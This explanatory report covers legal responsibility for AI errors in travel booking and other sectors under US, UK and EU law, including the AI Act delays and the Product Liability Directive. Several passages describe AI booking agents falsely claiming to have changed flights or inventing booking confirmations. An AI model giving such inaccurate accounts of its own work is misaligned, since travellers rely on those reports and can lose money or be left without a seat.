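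An agent can fail a task without reporting anything false. One that admits it could not change a flight gets the same score as one that falsely claims it did, though the false claim is far more dangerous to a traveller. Sometimes a failure is even a good result for the customer. Anthropic described a task in which a customer wanted to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy did not allow. Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the cabin first and then changed the flight, which the written policy permitted. The test marked this as a failure because the expected answer was a refusal.

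In 2026, the consultancy Bain & Company tested agents on the real booking sites of several major European and North American airlines and two large online travel agencies. It used browser agents, the travel agencies' own AI tools, and airline links generated from prompts. None of these reliably reached the payment page, although they did better with the travel agencies than with the airlines. Browser agents often got stuck on basic controls such as date pickers and looped for 10 to 20 minutes before giving up and sending the user to another site.

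Bain counted a booking as successful once the agent reached the payment page, but the Lisbon booking failed later, during payment and ticketing. Bain's trials therefore show that agents had trouble with websites built for people, but can't show how often they invent confirmations. Some obstacles were deliberate security measures, such as identity checks, so failures don't always mean the model performed badly. Bain also advises companies on technology and urges airlines to make their systems easier for agents to use, which gives it an interest in a dramatic result.

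A more useful test would interrupt bookings on purpose. Researchers could make the price change, the payment fail or the ticket request time out, then count how often the agent's last message matched the airline's record. It would also help to report false confirmations separately from double purchases and from failures that the agent correctly reported.

### What consumer law requires

US law prohibits airlines and ticket agents from unfair or deceptive practices in selling air travel. The Department of Transportation considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. The department doesn't have to prove intent. A false "confirmed" message from an airline's own AI could meet this test. The department can investigate and seek penalties, but passengers can't sue under this law. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a similar ban on most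 other businesses, including hotels and AI companies.

American passengers may find it harder than Moffatt did to recover their losses in court. The Airline Deregulation Act blocks many state-law claims about airlines' prices and services. Passengers can still sue an airline for breaking its own contractual promises, but the outcome could depend largely on whether the court treats the chatbot's answer as part of the contract.

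The EU's package travel rules are more specific about booking errors. They cover combinations such as a flight and hotel sold together, but not a flight sold alone. A trader who agrees to arrange a package is liable for booking errors unless the traveller caused them or they result from unavoidable and extraordinary circumstances. Using an AI agent doesn't remove this liability. The trader must also provide general information about passport and visa requirements before the sale, so a package seller whose chatbot gave the wrong visa answer Pollard received would be in a weaker position than the maker of a general chatbot. The EU has been revising these rules, so some details may change.

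In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine businesses up to 10% of their global turnover for breaking consumer law, including by misleading customers. Under its guidance on AI agents, a business is responsible for what its agent tells customers, as it would be for an employee. The guidance isn't binding, but the law behind it is. The guidance is aimed at businesses that use agents to deal with customers, so it offers less help to a traveller whose own assistant makes a mistake.

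### When the mistake comes from the traveller's own assistant

Responsibility depends largely on who chose and controlled the AI:

| Who used the AI | Example of an error | Whom the traveller can probably pursue |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | Its chatbot invents a refund rule | The airline |
| Online travel agency | Its agent confirms a flight without buying a ticket | The agency |
| Package seller in the EU | Its agent books a hotel in the wrong city | The seller, under the rule on booking errors |
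| Traveller | A personal assistant books Birmingham, Alabama, instead of Birmingham, England | Perhaps the assistant's maker, but usually not the airline |

In the last example, the airline displayed the correct destination and sold the ticket it was asked for. The traveller had given the assistant her login and card details, so the airline has a good argument that the order was hers. If the assistant instead invents a booking confirmation, she has no contract with the airline. She could claim against the assistant's maker, but the maker's terms may limit its liability, and it may argue that she should have checked. US regulators could also ask whether an AI company that arranges flights counts as a ticket agent. The legal definition includes businesses that arrange air travel, but it's unclear whether this covers a general assistant acting for the buyer.

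On 11 November 2026, United Airlines banned AI agents from booking flights for travellers, citing security risks and federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers* (Vasile, 2026) reports that United also warned that these tools could make unintended purchases or spend customers' air miles. United gave the example of the safety rule that passengers must confirm their bags contain no banned items. An AI agent could tick this box without being able to inspect the bag.

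United Airlines bans passengers from using AI agents to book or change tickets or to buy anything else, even if they supervise the agent and approve each action, according to the contract terms quoted in Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*. Schlappig notes that the wording is broad enough that it could also affect tools that search for flights bookable with air miles. Cross (2026), in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*, reports that United can cancel reservations that break the rule. A traveller could therefore lose a real, correctly booked flight because an agent booked it. Cross also reports a commercial motive, since United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, wants to avoid a new intermediary between the airline and its customers.

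Where airlines allow agents, a few checks would prevent most of the errors described here. Before payment, the agent should display the airport codes, countries, dates, passenger names and total price, and wait for the traveller's approval. The bank or payment service should enforce a spending limit, so that the agent can't override it. After payment, the software should look up the ticket in the airline's records and alert the traveller if it can't find it.

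These checks are most useful on the day of purchase. US rules generally require airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to allow free cancellation within 24 hours, if the customer books directly at least a week before departure. In the EU and UK, the usual 14-day right to cancel online purchases doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms for specific dates. A traveller there who realises the next morning that they booked a flight to the wrong Birmingham may have to pay to change it, depending on the fare rules.

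## European laws that apply across the sectors

Two EU laws apply to medicine, industry, finance and travel. The AI Act sets duties for companies that make or use AI systems. The new Product Liability Directive gives people a right to compensation when a defective product, including software, injures them or damages their property. Neither law sets a permitted error rate, and the directive does not cover purely financial losses. The UK has left the EU, so the British patients and savers in earlier sections have to rely on British law.

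### How the AI Act sorts uses by risk

A company's duties under the AI Act depend on what its AI system is for, not on how often the system hallucinates. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. For chatbots and systems that generate text or images, the main duty is to disclose that AI is involved. Most other uses carry few specific duties. Separate rules cover the makers of general-purpose models, such as the models behind ChatGPT.

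Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the current test for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. Most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients meets this test, because the EU's medical device rules usually require such an assessment. An AI scribe that isn't a medical device doesn't meet the test, even if it adds an invented finding, such as a rash, to a patient's notes.

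A system can also be high-risk because its use appears on a list in the Act. The list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and AI that assesses whether a person is creditworthy. It does not include chemical plants, so AI that shuts down a chemical reactor is high-risk only if it is part of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, that an outside body must assess.

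The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the delay took effect on 27 July, six days before many of those rules were due to apply.

| Use | Class | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software that an outside body has to assess | High-risk | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
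| Safety component in the electricity, gas or water supply | High-risk | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness | High-risk | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Travel chatbot, or a general chatbot such as ChatGPT | Duty to disclose that it is AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

An airline's chatbot already has to tell customers that it is AI, unless this is obvious. Makers of systems that generate text must also mark the text in a machine-readable way. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Neither measure helps a traveller recognise a false answer.

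The delay can last longer for high-risk systems already on sale. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which changed the dates, requires a credit system sold before December 2027 to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside a product counts as a significant change.

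The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation will govern it instead, and the European Commission has to add equivalent AI safety requirements to that regulation by August 2028.

Some systems are still hard to classify, such as the AI assistant that gave an engineer a pressure limit of 12 bar for a vessel rated for 10. Its maker could argue that it only assists users, and the Omnibus excludes such systems from the definition of a safety component. But the exclusion does not apply if a system's failure would endanger health and safety, which a wrong pressure limit could do. The maker of a general assistant probably has the better argument, because the Omnibus ties a safety function to the purpose the provider intended.

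The EU AI Act exempts a system on its high-risk list if the system only does preparatory work and poses no significant risk, but never if it profiles people. A system that only summarizes loan applications for a bank might qualify, while one that also rates the applicant's reliability probably would not, though either could produce a summary with an invented salary. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

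### Duties on accuracy, oversight, logs and incidents

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which its provider must state in the instructions. Before selling the system, the provider must test it against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. The Act sets no permitted error rate and leaves the numbers to the provider.

Suppose one company tests its credit system on simple applications and accepts errors in 2% of them, while another uses difficult applications and accepts 5%. Both systems might comply with the EU AI Act, and the second might be better. A bank would see both figures but could not compare them without a common test. The Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, which could eventually solve this problem. Until then, much depends on the provider's own judgement, because credit and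 infrastructure systems on the Act's high-risk list don't currently need an outside assessment.

The oversight rules require the system to be designed so that people can monitor it, override its output and stop it safely. They also specify that the people in charge should be able to stay aware of automation bias. However, they don't require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

High-risk systems must also record events automatically, so companies can spot risks and trace problems. For most of these systems, the Act doesn't list what the log must contain. If a log records when the AI summarised a loan application but not what it wrote, it would be little help to someone checking whether the AI had invented the applicant's salary.

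Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

The word "indirectly" matters because hallucinations usually cause harm through a person who believes them. But the definition leaves out a false diagnosis that a nurse catches in time, and probably an ordinary financial loss. Incident reports will therefore miss many of the errors that could reveal a dangerous pattern before anyone is hurt.

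### When software is defective

An injured person can't use the AI Act to claim compensation, but may be able to claim under the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) without proving that the company was careless. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and makes clear that software is a product, even if it runs in the cloud or is free. It exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

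EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* states that the new rules cover products placed on the market after that date. The 1985 rules still apply to older products, but a substantial modification can bring an old product under the new ones. For a chatbot, such a modification might be an update that gives it an unforeseen purpose and creates a new hazard.

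A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use it, including some kinds of misuse. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company can't exclude its liability in its terms. OpenAI therefore could not defeat a claim just by citing its statement that ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis.

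A false answer doesn't automatically prove a defect. A court could decide that the public knows chatbots make mistakes and is not entitled to expect every answer to be right. Releasing a safer model doesn't prove that the old one was defective either. A company can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but this would be difficult for hallucination, which developers have measured for years.

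The directive treats software, but not information, as a product, which creates the biggest uncertainty for chatbots. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was separate from the printed paper.

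A chatbot's maker could argue that false medical advice is information too. An injured user could reply that the newspaper printed a finished text, whereas the chatbot produced its advice by running software. The directive also keeps manufacturers liable if they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. The user's argument is reasonable, but courts can't settle the question until they receive claims under the new rules. There is much less doubt about software that opens a valve, because it does more than supply information.

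### When a court may presume a defect

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive makes this easier in five situations:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence when it has to | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
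| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the AI is complex, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both |

The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions. They could still matter a great deal in a case like that of the man who ate sodium bromide, whose doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant records, such as a stored chat. If the company refuses, the court must presume a defect.

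Under the directive, an injured person can establish a presumed defect by showing that a product breached mandatory safety rules, including those in the AI Act. For example, a high-risk system might lack the logs that the Act requires. Because the Act has been postponed, a patient harmed by diagnostic software in early 2028 could not yet rely on its logging duty, though breaches of the medical device rules could still count.

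### Four losses compared

The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss of data not used for work. It compensates people, not companies. An injured person can claim resulting costs such as lost wages, but nobody can claim for a financial loss alone.

In this comparison, all four losses happen in an EU country and involve products sold after 9 December 2026:

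| What happens | Can the directive apply? | Other possible claims |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot recommends a poison as a salt substitute, and a patient eats it | Yes, for the injury and its costs, if the court treats the answer as a defect in software and not just as information | Negligence under national law |
| Faulty AI in a controller causes an explosion at a plant | Yes, for injured people and neighbours' homes, but not for the plant's own losses | The plant's contract with its supplier |
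| A chatbot invents a pension rule, and a saver has to pay a tax charge | No | Contract, consumer or other national law |
| An AI agent falsely confirms a flight, and a traveller has no seat | No | Contract, consumer or other national law |

Suppose the explosion costs a worker €60,000 in medical bills and lost wages, does €40,000 of damage to a neighbour's house, and costs the plant €5 million in equipment and lost production. The directive could cover the worker's and neighbour's €100,000, but not the plant's €5 million. The worker and neighbour could claim against the controller's maker, and against the AI's supplier if the AI component was defective. An operator's failure to notice a warning would not reduce what these companies owe the worker. But a court could reduce the compensation of someone whose own carelessness contributed to the injury, such as a patient who ignored a clear warning.

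The saver has a more basic problem, because the directive covers unsafe products rather than ones that merely work badly. A chatbot that gets pension rules wrong is unreliable, but it doesn't injure anyone or damage property. If she pays for the chatbot, she may have a contract claim, though the terms might limit what she can recover. Otherwise she depends on consumer law or national rules on careless advice, and countries differ on whether they compensate purely financial loss.

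The traveller is better placed if the agent belonged to the airline or a travel agency, because she may have a contract with the company or a claim for negligent misrepresentation similar to the one Jake Moffatt won in Canada. If she used her own assistant, she is in much the same position as the saver. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses caused by its AI agent. The directive would not shift those losses to the bank.

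### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue companies whose carelessness with AI caused harm. Under it, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. This might have helped some people prove claims for financial losses. But the saver would still have had to show fault, and her country's law would have had to cover her kind of loss.

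The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability rules in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). When the European Parliament debated AI on 22 October 2026, Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member, spoke to Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* about the gaps the withdrawal left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies build, adapt and sell the same system.

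Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer is liable. The comparison is a good argument for product liability, but the new directive already covers software that injures people. Her call to cover testing and development addresses a clearer gap, because a company can avoid liability under the directive by proving it had not yet put the product on the market or into service.

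Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. Keeping the existing rules would spare companies the cost of another law, and it is too early to judge how well the Product Liability Directive works. But as Stanciuc points out, parts of the AI Act are not yet in force. The Act also enforces its duties through fines, so a company that broke it would not have to refund the saver's tax charge.
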